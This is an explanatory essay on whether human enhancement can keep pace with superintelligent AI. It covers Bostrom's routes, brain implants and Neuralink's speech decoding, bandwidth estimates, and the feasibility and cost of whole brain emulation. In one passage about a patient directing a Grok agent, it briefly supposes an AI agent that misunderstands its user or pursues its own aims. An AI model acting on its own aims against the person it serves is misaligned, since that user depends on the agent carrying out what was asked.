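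Bostrom considers five routes to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks of people. *SRG 4*, a set of notes for an online reading group on his book, summarises what he expected from several of them. Better nutrition could bring modest gains. Genetic methods might eventually produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. These methods include many rounds of embryo selection within a single human generation, and "spell-checking" the genome to remove the mutations that everyone carries. He thought brain implants were unlikely to produce superintelligence.

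Bostrom was more confident that superintelligence would eventually arrive because there were several routes to it. He thought emulation and biological enhancement were both likely to succeed after enough gradual progress, while the path to AI was less clear and might involve sudden jumps. In this part of the book, he treated enhancement as another route to superintelligence rather than as protection from it.

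A participant in the reading group made the same point by replacing the machine with a person in I. J. Good's argument about self-improving machines. In this parody, the first "ultraintelligent person" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided the person was "docile enough to tell us how to keep them under control". Another participant objected that even someone far more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would not have time to become an expert in everything. That makes a single enhanced person less dangerous than the parody implies, but also less useful against a machine that can run many copies of itself, each working on a different field.

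Bostrom includes augmentation as one of four kinds of motivation selection. In the other three, designers write an AI's rules or goals directly, give it modest aims that keep its activities within narrow limits, or give it a procedure for working out what it ought to value.

Those three methods require putting suitable motives into a machine. Augmentation avoids that step by starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, though the enhancement must still preserve them. It can't be used on an AI built from scratch, which has no acceptable motives to begin with. The natural candidates are enhanced people, emulations and perhaps organisations. A candidate's behaviour before enhancement is some reassurance, but nobody has seen how a person behaves with the powers of a superintelligence.

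### Does it matter where the idea belongs?

The classification affects what would count as success. If enhancement is a response by society, the aim is a balance of power between humans and AIs whose goals nobody has made safe. Many people would have to be enhanced, and they would have to keep improving for as long as the AIs did. If enhancement is a way of choosing a superintelligence's motives, one mind or a small group might be enough, but it would have to reach superintelligence before any dangerous rival, and the outcome would depend heavily on its character.

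These two aims lead to different policies. Someone who wants a balance of power has reason to make enhancement cheap and widely available, as Musk hoped to do with implants, though a few dangerous people might then gain extraordinary abilities. If the aim is a trustworthy superintelligence, there is reason to be very selective, because each additional candidate's motives must be checked. Everyone else would then depend on the people who were selected.

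Sotala and Yampolskiy treat enhancement as a societal response, but some of their own examples fit Bostrom's category better. A research team of sped-up uploads, for example, would depend on the motives of a few powerful minds and would not put humans in general on a level with AI. They also suggest that an AGI could learn human values by working out an upload's goals directly from its brain, with the upload giving feedback, which would make a technology for changing humans a tool for building Friendly AI.

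The internal constraints they discuss also include an approach close to uploading, which is to build AGIs with human-like architectures. These would copy mechanisms from the human brain without copying any particular person. Such an AGI might be easier to build than one that learns human values in some other way. But a slightly inaccurate copy might not have human values, and an exact reproduction of human psychology would probably lose out to more efficient designs. An upload of a real person might have values closer to human ones, but it would face the same competition.

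### Why attention went to AI design

The survey authors did not rule out enhancement, but they put most of their effort into AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the main reason when they discuss integrating AGIs with society. They argue that any effective way of doing so would need safe AGIs, and that the right safe design could lead to a good outcome even in a hard takeoff, so they thought it better to work on the design. Similar reasoning applies to enhancement. If AGI will eventually overtake even uploads, people will need safe AI whether or not they enhance themselves. Sotala and Yampolskiy generally agreed with those who wanted to fund research on safe AGI as the primary solution.

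That argument shows that safe AI is eventually needed, but not that working on it directly is always the best way to get it. If the problem is too hard for today's researchers to solve in time, extra years or better minds could help more than further research on machine goals. Salamon was exploring that possibility with emulation, and Sotala and Yampolskiy partly conceded the point when they wrote that uploading might give researchers more time.

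There were also practical reasons to work on safe AI. Researchers could start on the theory immediately, while uploading depended on technology that nobody had. Sotala and Yampolskiy agreed with Yudkowsky that early research might show whole classes of AI design to be unsafe before anyone had invested heavily in them. Yampolskiy observed that work on confining AI was close to computer security and other well-funded fields, and was "highly publishable". Most of these people worked in computing or philosophy, several of them at an institute that wanted to build Friendly AI. This may have influenced their choice of problem, though a neuroscientist with the same doubts about timing could well have made the same choice.

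## Can a brain–computer interface make a person more intelligent?

Yampolskiy was hopeful about brain implants and Bostrom was doubtful, but both were largely guessing, because very few people then had an implant that could read their intentions. Patients have since used implants to play chess, keep a full-time job and telephone their families, and one has used an implant to set an AI agent to work. In each case the implant restored an ability lost to illness or injury. The argument for merging depends on healthy people gaining new abilities, which is much harder to show.

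### From spikes to words

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode in the brain picks up the spikes of the few neurons closest to it. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on thin, flexible threads, while many academic teams use stiff arrays of about a hundred electrodes. A chip amplifies the signals, and software counts the spikes each electrode detects in intervals of a few hundredths of a second.

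A decoder then turns the counts into a command. The simplest kind of decoder is a weighted sum:

v = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here v is the speed of a cursor in one direction, r₁ to rₙ are the firing rates at n electrodes, and the weights w₁ to wₙ determine how much each electrode counts. To find the weights, researchers ask the participant to imagine following a moving target, and a computer adjusts the weights until v matches the target's movement. After that, the participant controls the cursor by attempting to move.

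Decoding speech takes a more complicated model, but the training is similar. Particle.news' *Neuralink Shows Brain Implant Turning Thought Into Spoken Words for ALS Patient* describes how engineers trained such a model for Kenneth Shock, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Shock first spoke sentences aloud, then mouthed them, then only imagined saying them. The model learned which patterns of brain activity went with which phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, and assembled the phonemes into words. A computer spoke the words in a copy of his voice from before he fell ill.

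Speech decoders usually also contain a language model, which chooses the most likely word when the brain signal is unclear. Some of the fluency therefore comes from software trained on English, so a low error rate does not mean that the electrodes picked up every sound.

None of this requires a deep understanding of the brain, because the decoder needs only a reliable correlation between spikes and intended words, and a few hundred neurons out of about 86 billion can be enough to provide one. Writing information into the brain is harder, because engineers have to cause the right activity instead of recognising it. A pulse of current excites whatever cells and fibres lie near the electrode, including some with different functions. A known layout in the tissue helps a great deal. For example, neighbouring points on the retina correspond to neighbouring points in the scene, and part of the brain's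 surface contains a map of the body for touch. Nobody has a similar map for abstract ideas such as that of a prime number.

### Musk's bandwidth argument

Musk's case for Neuralink rests on bandwidth, the rate at which a channel can carry information. People take in a lot of information through their eyes but put out very little through their fingers, so Musk thinks a faster link would let them work with AI as one system. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, quote him in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) as saying that "we have a bandwidth problem", but they think he is wrong about where the problem is.

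The argument assumes that thoughts are queuing up inside the head, waiting for a faster way out. One can test this roughly by measuring how much information people produce. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If all 26 letters and the space were equally common, each would carry about 4.75 bits. English is so predictable, however, that a character in running text carries only about one. A person speaking at 150 words a minute, with six characters to a word including the space, therefore produces

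150 × 6 × 1 ÷ 60 = 15 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister assume five characters per word and calculate rates of 13 bits per second for a lecturer and 10 for someone typing 120 words a minute. Most people type much more slowly. The average was 51 words a minute, or a little over 4 bits per second, in a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers described in The New York Times (2024).

To check whether the tongue and fingers are simply slow, as Musk supposes, Zheng and Meister looked at feats in which muscles matter less. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A champion did this in 5.5 seconds, at 11.8 bits per second. The record holder for memorising a shuffled deck of cards took in about 226 bits in 12.74 seconds, or nearly 18 bits per second.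 Blindfold cubers also spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, which suggests that their hands are not what holds them back.

Zheng and Meister use results like these to estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit more than a billion. They predict that Musk's brain would also communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest he could just use a telephone.

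### Is 10 bits per second right?

The figure is rough. Zheng and Meister's own list includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech in 17 languages. Much of the difference comes from how researchers treat context. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to measure how surprising each word in recorded English conversations was, given the words before it. They got 13 bits per second, which they consider an upper limit because listeners can also use gestures and surroundings to guess what comes next. The rate of 39 includes information that listeners already have from following the conversation.

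A more serious objection is that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports a comment by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to this kind of control. Standing up, walking and recovering from a stumble take a lot of rapid signalling that never reaches awareness. But Sauerbrei told The New York Times that, for conscious tasks, Zheng and Meister's argument was "pretty airtight".

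Paradromics, which sells high-bandwidth implants, estimates the information rate of human movement in *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*. The calculation assumes 14 major joint groups, ten possible positions for each, and ten snapshots a second, which gives 14 × log₂10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. It treats every joint as free to jump to any position at every snapshot. Real joints move smoothly and together, so most of each snapshot is predictable from the last, and the true rate must be considerably lower. The company makes a better point when it says that hearing a description of the Grand Canyon is no substitute for seeing it. That is a good reason to build better implants for blind people, but it has little to do with intelligence.

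All these measurements also come from people using ordinary bodies. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) allows that a faster stream of plans or meanings might exist in the brain, though its size is an open question, but doubts that more electrodes would release it. An implant may record an enormous amount of neural data, but software can interpret only part of it, and the person still has to choose and confirm what they mean to say. Adding electrodes makes the recording richer and the decoding more accurate without speeding up the person's decisions.

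Musk's case for merging with AI through higher bandwidth depends on the hidden stream being very large. If an implant raised a speaker from 15 bits per second to the highest estimate for speech, 39, the gain would be less than threefold. That would be useful, but it is hard to see how it would turn a person and an AI into one mind. Zheng and Meister haven't proved that no faster stream exists, but nobody has found one.

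### What patients can do with an implant

In February 2024 Musk said that Neuralink's first patient could move a computer mouse by thinking (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk claims Neuralink’s first patient implanted with brain chip*). The patient, Noland Arbaugh, was soon playing online chess. Neuralink later reported that his best score on a target-clicking test was 8 bits per second. Such tests treat every target as equally likely, so the score is not exactly comparable to bits of English text, but it is in the same range as ordinary typing. An earlier academic implant that decoded imagined handwriting reached 90 characters a minute, which Zheng and Meister put at 1.5 bits per second.

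Synchron, a competitor, implants its device without opening the skull. Doctors thread it through a vein in the neck to a blood vessel beside the part of the brain that controls movement, where 16 electrodes record through the vessel wall. Synchron reported in 2024 that six severely paralysed people had used the device in an American trial, and that after a year it had caused no deaths or lasting disability. The signal is weaker from inside a blood vessel, and users mostly make simple selections on a screen.

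Speech has improved fastest. Each result below comes from a single participant. Most of the figures are from *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026), in which the Chinese technology writer 老孙去也 argues that Neuralink is not yet in first place.

| Team | Participant | Speed or use | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | Person with ALS | 62 words a minute | 23.8%, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words |
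| University of California, San Francisco, 2023 | Woman with severe paralysis | 78 words a minute | About 25%, from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words |
| University of California, Davis, 2026 | Man with ALS | More than 3,800 hours over 19 months | 0.8%, on sentences the researchers supplied |
| Neuralink, October 2026 | Person with ALS, in the first week of use | 75 words a minute | 5.8%, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words |

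The tests differed too much for a ranking. Decoding a sentence that appears on a screen is easier than decoding whatever someone chooses to say, and Neuralink has not said which its participant was doing. The company plans to enrol about six people in this trial, called VOICE (IT之家, *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破*, 2026). The trial's main purpose is to count harms from the device or the surgery over twelve months, and speech is a secondary measure. *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) reports that a third participant had joined by September. Neuralink had announced 21 participants across all its trials by March (Wyde, 2026).

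The Davis result is the most impressive because it comes from ordinary life rather than a demonstration, which cannot show that a system will still be useful after a year and a half. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, describes a man who works full time with the implant. Researchers no longer need to be present when he uses it, because his family learned to connect and start it. He has produced more than 180,000 sentences, talking to relatives and colleagues and taking part in video meetings.

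Other groups are catching up. Paradromics announced in September 2026 that the first user of its Connexus implant, a Michigan woman with motor neurone disease, had answered open-ended questions in her own words and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. In China, a Shanghai team reported in 2025 that it had decoded Mandarin at about 50 characters a minute from electrodes on the surface of an epilepsy patient's brain. Researchers at Tsinghua University use only eight electrodes and place them outside the brain's protective membrane. A paralysed man used their device to operate a glove that grips objects for him.

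Neuralink's participant spoke at 75 words a minute, half the rate of the healthy speaker in the calculation above, or about 7.5 bits per second before subtracting errors. That is a major improvement for someone who had been picking out letters with their eyes, but most people who can talk would find it frustratingly slow.

### The patient who started an AI agent

At the end of October 2026, Neuralink showed Kenneth Shock starting an AI agent with imagined speech. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), described this as connecting Grok, the model from Musk's AI company, to a human brain. Shock imagined saying "Hey Neuralink", followed by the task he wanted done. An agent running on Grok took control of his computer and opened YouTube.

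Shock chose the goal, put it into words and produced the brain activity that goes with saying them. The implant recorded that activity, and the decoder turned it into a phrase. Grok worked out which steps the task required and carried them out on the screen. Grok did not appear to send anything back into his brain. He could follow its work by looking at the screen, as anyone else in the room could.

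The demonstration was one of eight new features that Neuralink's engineers built in 72 hours while staying at Shock's home. Another showed him his brain signals live, so he could try different ways of imagining speech and see which produced the strongest response. He also called his wife, whom he had got to know over the phone, and after seven years with ALS he could joke with her that way again.

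A user moving a cursor may need dozens or even hundreds of small movements and clicks to finish a task that an agent can do from one sentence. An eight-word instruction carries about 48 bits, which even a slow decoder can deliver in several seconds. 新智元 reasonably points out that the agent multiplies what a user can accomplish with each thought, without adding electrodes.

This is a problem for Musk's argument, though, because the more an AI agent can do with one sentence, the less anyone needs a faster link to it. A healthy person could have given Grok the same instruction aloud, faster and without surgery. The demonstration let a man who cannot speak use an AI agent as other people already can, which is valuable. But it did not join his thinking to Grok's, and he would have been as vulnerable as any other user if the agent had misunderstood him or pursued its own aims.

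Shock previously had to press a button before and after speaking, but the software now detects from his brain activity when he is about to speak. Jiang points out that a speech implant has to distinguish words a person means to say from words they are reading silently, imagining or deliberately holding back. This difficulty will grow as implants improve. Without confirmation, the computer might say something the person had just decided not to say, but having to confirm every sentence would make communication slower.

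### Writing to the senses and to memory

In the first version of their paper, from August 2024, Zheng and Meister wrote that after decades of work on eye implants, every patient was still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. That verdict now looks too harsh. Science Corporation's PRIMA implant is a chip two millimetres wide that sits under the retina and receives images from a camera mounted on glasses. In a European trial published in 2025, 38 older people who had lost their central vision received one. Of the 32 tested after a year, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart. The vision it provides is black and white, covers a small area and is far less sharp than normal sight.

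Researchers have also used brain implants to produce a sense of touch. In an experiment published in 2021, a paralysed man controlled a robotic arm through one set of electrodes while another set stimulated the part of his brain that registers touch. With the stimulation on, he took about 10 seconds to pick up and move an object, down from about 21. He already knew what he wanted to do, and the extra information helped him control the arm.

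Memory is closer to intelligence. In 2018 Robert Hampson's team at Wake Forest reported tests on eight people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. They recorded the patterns that appeared when each person remembered something correctly, then stimulated the hippocampus with that person's own patterns during later tests, so they didn't need to know what the patterns meant. Scores rose by about 35 percent over each person's starting level.

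This is the best evidence that an implant can improve thinking as well as communicate it, but it is still thin. The group was small, the tasks were short, and many people with this kind of epilepsy have poor memories, which may remain below average even after improving by a third. The technique also only helped patients remember things they had seen for themselves, and did not give them new knowledge.

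### Bostrom's objections

*SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's three objections to brain implants as a route to superintelligence. The implants carry serious health risks, they have to compete with the good channels people already have, and other bottlenecks in the brain would probably limit the gain. Bostrom also doubted that anyone could download thoughts directly from one brain to another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

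Brain implants carry health risks, though these may shrink. Surgery can cause bleeding or infection. Within weeks of Arbaugh's operation, some of the threads had pulled out of his brain, and engineers had to change the decoding software to make up for the lost signals. Some patients' personalities have changed after deep brain stimulation. A company can also fail while people still have its implants in their bodies. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported* notes that hundreds of blind people have useless or failing eye implants that nobody will repair. Devices like Synchron's may lower the surgical risk, and longer trials will show how large that risk is. But a patient who cannot speak has much more to gain from an implant than a healthy office worker does.

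Bostrom's point about existing channels has held up well for information coming in. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that the human retina sends the brain about ten million bits per second. No implant comes close to that, and sending more wouldn't help much. *Vision* (2025), a paper on how the brain processes visual input, cites a finding from the 1950s that people can recognise only about 40 bits per second of the roughly one megabyte that arrives from the retina. A good diagram would therefore do more than a faster connection to help an AI convey something to a person quickly.

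Output from the person to the machine is the weaker channel. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a paper on how people work with AI agents, puts the natural limit for spoken instructions at about 20 bits per second and sees much more room to improve what the agent shows the person. It adds that better displays cannot speed up an exchange when the person's instructions are the slow part. An implant could help there if people had instructions ready faster than they could say them. It would also let them give instructions silently or with their hands full. Millions of people might eventually want an implant for these reasons, but a more convenient way to give instructions would not make them more intelligent.

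### Could an implant extend thought instead of transmitting it?

The best reply to the bottleneck objection is that an implant might widen the bottleneck itself. It could hold more items than working memory can, or do part of the reasoning. Such a device would be a step towards an exocortex. Bandwidth to the outside world would then matter much less, because the extra thinking would happen inside the combined brain and implant.

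Storage would not be an obstacle. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in 10 bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Everything that person consciously learned would fit on a cheap memory stick. The difficulty is bringing the right item to mind at the right moment, in a form the rest of the brain can use. If the answer has to arrive as words or pictures, the implant does the same job as a search engine but is much harder to install.

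To overcome the bottleneck in human thought, engineers would have to know what causes it, and nobody does. People seem able to pursue only one line of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. A shortage of neurons does not seem to be the cause. Zheng and Meister describe a simulated circuit of just 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of simple decisions, and they note that the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit fly brains. If the brain already has spare neurons that it can't use for a second line of thought, adding artificial hardware may not help.

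The same finding leaves some room for hope. If the limit doesn't come from a lack of neurons, it might come from how the brain organises them, and a small change in the right place could have a large effect. This is speculation, and no experiment has come close to showing it.

Jiang argues that physical skills cannot be downloaded into a brain, as kung fu is in science fiction. A pianist's skill depends on that pianist's hands, muscles and hearing as well as on brain activity, so the same pattern of activity in another person's brain would not fit that person's body. Stimulation might speed up practice but could not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract concepts, which matter more for keeping up with AI, could be written directly into the brain.

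### Do brains need a common format?

Research seems at first to have answered one of Bostrom's points, the one about concepts. Each decoder is trained on one person's brain, so an implant can read brains that don't share a common format. People can also learn to work with the decoder, as Shock did when he used the live picture of his signals to find a clearer way of imagining speech.

But speech decoders mostly avoid the problem of concepts. They work on brain activity connected with the movements of speech, which produce a few dozen sounds that speakers of a language share. By that stage, the person has already put the thought into words. Bostrom's objection was about thoughts that haven't yet been put into words, which would be much harder to decode.

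The evidence on whether people share the same concepts is mixed. Xie and Alanwar describe a study of common nouns in which researchers found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of a word such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that everyone else shared theirs. In another study they describe, speakers of English, Chinese and French heard the same story, and their brain activity fitted into one common conceptual space. People's concepts may therefore differ in detail but have much the same overall arrangement. If so, a computer could perhaps learn two brains and translate between them without a standard format.

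That would weaken Bostrom's objection but not remove it. The translator would still have to write its result into the second brain, and nobody knows how to produce a chosen concept there with electric current. People also already share a language, which they spent years learning and which works fairly well. When Shock rang his wife, the implant turned his intended words into sound, which she heard and understood in the ordinary way.

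### Patients and healthy people

MIT Technology Review reported that Musk accepted early on that Neuralink would have to treat a disease before it could attempt telepathy. That is a sensible way to build a company, and treating patients will teach engineers how to make implants safer and longer lasting. But better treatment does not necessarily lead step by step to enhancement. A speech implant improves by getting closer to natural speech, and even a perfect one would only let patients speak as well as healthy people already do.

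An implant that strengthened memory could raise it above the normal level, because there is no obvious reason the improvement would stop there. To show enhancement, researchers would need healthy volunteers, or at least patients with normal memories, to score higher with the device than they ever had without it. Ethics committees have good reason to refuse brain surgery for that purpose alone, so the evidence is likely to come slowly, from people who need electrodes for some other condition.

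A fair test of implants that connect people to AI would give everyone the same AI model and the same difficult problems, then compare people who use the model through an implant with people who type or talk. Nobody has run that test on healthy volunteers. Implants work at about half the speed of speech, so the people who talk would probably do better.

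## Would copying human minds into computers close the gap?

An uploaded mind would already be running on a computer, so it would not need a faster link to one. A faithful copy of a brain would presumably keep the brain's bottlenecks, including the limit of about 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister describe. But a copy running at ten times normal speed would do ten times as much in a day as the original, and a hundred copies could work on a hundred different problems.

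This is largely why Sotala and Yampolskiy thought uploading was the most promising way to enhance people. Researchers could record everything that happened in an uploaded brain, in as much detail as they liked, and change any part of it without surgery. They could try a change on a copy first, then restore the earlier version if it went badly. Training a scientist takes decades, but they could duplicate an uploaded scientist in the time it takes to copy the files. No part of an uploaded mind would be slowed by living tissue. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Mind Uploading* (2014) that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological core entirely.

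Running an upload faster or making more copies of it would not make it any smarter, though. An uploaded mediocre mathematician would work faster but remain mediocre until someone found a way to improve the upload.

### What counts as a copy

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up the first detailed roadmap for making an upload, after a workshop in Oxford the year before. They distinguish an emulation from a simulation. Suppose that x(t) is the state of a brain at time t, I(t) is what comes in through the senses and O(t) is the resulting behaviour:

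x(t+1) = f(I(t), x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

The rule f turns each state into the next one, and g turns states into behaviour. A simulation only has to produce the right behaviour from the same inputs. An emulation must also follow the same f, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer very well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out. A true emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

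Sandberg and Bostrom argue that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. They would need a list of its parts, a map of the connections, and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. This works only if details below some level don't matter. To run an old computer game on a new machine, for example, a programmer has to reproduce what the old computer did with its bits but can ignore the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids have no such level, so predicting one exactly requires following its smallest movements. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that an emulation would have to track the spikes of individual neurons, and perhaps some of the chemistry inside them, but nobody has yet shown that they were right.

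### From a preserved brain to a running copy

The first step is to preserve a brain with chemicals and cut it into extremely thin slices, which would kill a living donor. Scanners that work on living people are far too coarse to show individual connections between neurons. Chalmers describes a gentler method in which tiny robots learn to imitate neurons and then replace them one by one, but no such robots exist.

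Electron microscopes then photograph the slices. At current rates, one microscope would need about 190,000 years to scan a human brain, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo whose author worked out many of its estimates with the AI model Claude. Thousands of microscopes could share the work. A newer method swells the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can show the connections, and might cut the total to about 16,000 microscope-years if engineers can combine the best existing equipment.

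Next, software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. These corrections took 33 person-years for the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, according to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that correcting the tracing would add $7–21 billion, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. AI has since made the tracing much more accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron, compared with $16,500 for the original map of a worm. At that rate, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would still cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion.

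The hardest step is working out what the traced parts do. A wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons but, as Mineault points out, not their exact strength, how long a signal takes to cross them, or the electrical properties of each cell. Electron microscopy also reveals very little about the chemicals that make whole groups of neurons more or less active. Researchers could fill some of these gaps by recording a living brain, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's nervous system.

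Learning is even harder to capture. Connections change strength over minutes and hours, and new ones grow over days. But imaging a connection in enough detail destroys it, so researchers cannot look at the same one before and after it changes. According to the memo, an upload without the right learning rules might behave plausibly for a few minutes but could not form new memories. Such an upload would be of little use as a safety researcher, however fast it ran.

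### What the fly can and cannot do

The last step, running the model, has gone furthest in the fruit fly. The FlyWire project's map of a female's brain, published in 2024, contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, the connections between neurons. In September 2026 an international team published a map of a male's brain and nerve cord with 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Because this map includes the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, modellers can now follow signals from the brain towards the muscles.

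In 2024 Philip Shiu's team turned a fly map into a very simple working model, which Mineault describes. Every neuron in it has the same properties. Each adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

wᵢⱼ = c × Aᵢⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses, with a minus sign if they quieten the receiving neuron, and c is a single constant for the whole brain that the team found by trial and error. Although this ignores nearly everything that the map leaves out, models of the whole fly brain have correctly predicted which circuits take part in feeding and grooming. That is encouraging for the idea that many details don't matter. But wiring determines much of what a fly does, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex, so the same shortcut may work much less well in people.

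In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, showed a simulated fly brain controlling a virtual body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the simulated fly walked, turned and cleaned its antennae but could not form a memory.

Lifelike movement is also weak evidence that a copy is faithful. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three co-authors connected a worm's neural wiring to a virtual fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the result walked very much like a real fly, even though worms have no legs. Mineault found a similar weakness in a popular demonstration of a virtual fly playing the video game Beat Saber. The demonstration's creator admitted that the fly had learned one track and could not play others.

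Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Working model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete since 1986 | Crawls, but cannot learn |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 in the female brain | Complete | Predicts some feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses (0.2% of the brain) | Pieces of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
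| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully corrected | Feasibility tests with simplified neurons |

The largest human-scale test, in 2024, ran 86 billion simplified neurons at about 1/120 of normal speed on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI. It could not copy any particular person's brain because there was no complete map of a human brain to work from. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human emulation is likely "a few decades" away.

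### The bird and the house

Yudkowsky argued that AI was likely to come before uploading. He compared uploading to upgrading a bird until it could carry passengers, while keeping it alive and healthy. He thought it would be much easier to work out the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747. Sotala and Yampolskiy offered an opposing analogy, in which someone who wants a sturdy house but knows nothing about architecture may do better to copy an existing house than to design a new one that might fall down.

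Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before brain emulation. AI systems now do a great deal of skilled intellectual work, while nobody has faithfully emulated even the roundworm, forty years after biologists mapped its 302 neurons. But engineers built these systems by training very large networks on human writing, whereas his analogy suggests they would first discover the principles of intelligence. They still understand only part of how those networks work. In a sense they, too, copied something they could not have designed, but they copied what people produce, which was plentiful and easy to read, instead of the brains that produced it. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, this is much closer to simulation than to emulation.

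The house analogy makes copying look too easy. A builder can see which walls hold up the roof and can get many other details wrong without harm, but nobody yet knows which details of a brain matter, and some of the likely ones don't appear in the scan. Unlike a house, a brain also changes its own structure with use. Sandberg and Bostrom did see an advantage in emulation, because its goal was well defined, whereas nobody could measure how far away AI was. Researchers can say today what a mouse emulation lacks, though it still lacks a great deal.

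Money may explain part of the result. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and the memo's author estimates its annual funding in the low tens of millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. Emulation might have come sooner if the funding gap had been smaller. But investors had good reason to prefer AI, because a language model can be a useful product even when it only partly works, while a partly working brain emulation is useful mostly to neuroscientists.

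### Moravec's doubt

Hans Moravec proposed uploading as a way for people to keep up with AGI, but he expected AGI to arrive first. He also thought uploads would be weaker than AGIs designed for computers unless they changed themselves into something radically unlike a human. The human mind evolved for a very different environment, and a faithful copy would keep its adaptations to that environment.

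Sotala and Yampolskiy add that programmers have to build an AGI so that they can modify it, or they could never finish it, whereas brains did not have to be easy to edit in order to evolve. An upload could test changes on copies of itself, but it might search for a long time before finding any that made it much more capable. Yudkowsky's bird analogy fits modifying an upload better than it fits copying a brain, because that is like trying to turn a living bird into an aeroplane without killing it.

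If Moravec is right, uploads will fall behind unless they change so much that they are human mainly in origin. Competition among uploads might also push them to become less human.

Uploads would also be expensive. The memo estimates that one upload running at normal speed would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mostly to hold its synapses in memory, costing about $40,000 an hour. The same chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. These figures are rough, and better methods might greatly reduce the hardware an upload needs. But by these estimates, uploads would start far behind AI models, which are also improving.

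### Buying time with a fast research team

Uploads might still be useful if they led for only a short time, which is the idea behind Sotala and Yampolskiy's sped-up team of safety researchers. If n people run at s times normal speed for T calendar years, then

years lived by each person = s × T

researcher-years of work = n × s × T

Suppose the team has 20 members, runs a thousand times faster than normal and has a one-year lead. Each member would live through 1,000 years in that time, and together they would do 20,000 researcher-years of work. Even a nine-hour lead would give each of them about a year. With that much time, the team might not have to cut corners on safety to stay ahead of its rivals.

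At realistic speeds the gain is much smaller. The memo's author expects early uploads to run at no more than about five times normal speed. The same 20 people would then live through five years in one and do 100 researcher-years of work. They would need 400,000 chips and about $7 billion. A laboratory could get as many researcher-years for far less by hiring 100 people for a year. But hiring them wouldn't provide five years of one person's continuous thought in a single year, which might matter for a problem whose steps have to be solved in order.

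The speed limit arises because the chips simulate the brain one small step at a time. The model updates every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the chips must finish and exchange results before the next update. At s times normal speed, they have 100/s microseconds per update. The calculations alone take about 11 microseconds, so a fivefold speed-up, which allows 20 microseconds, is possible, but a tenfold one is not. At a thousand times normal speed, the chips would have a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels 30 metres. Special hardware could raise the limit, but a thousandfold speed-up would require a very different kind of computer.

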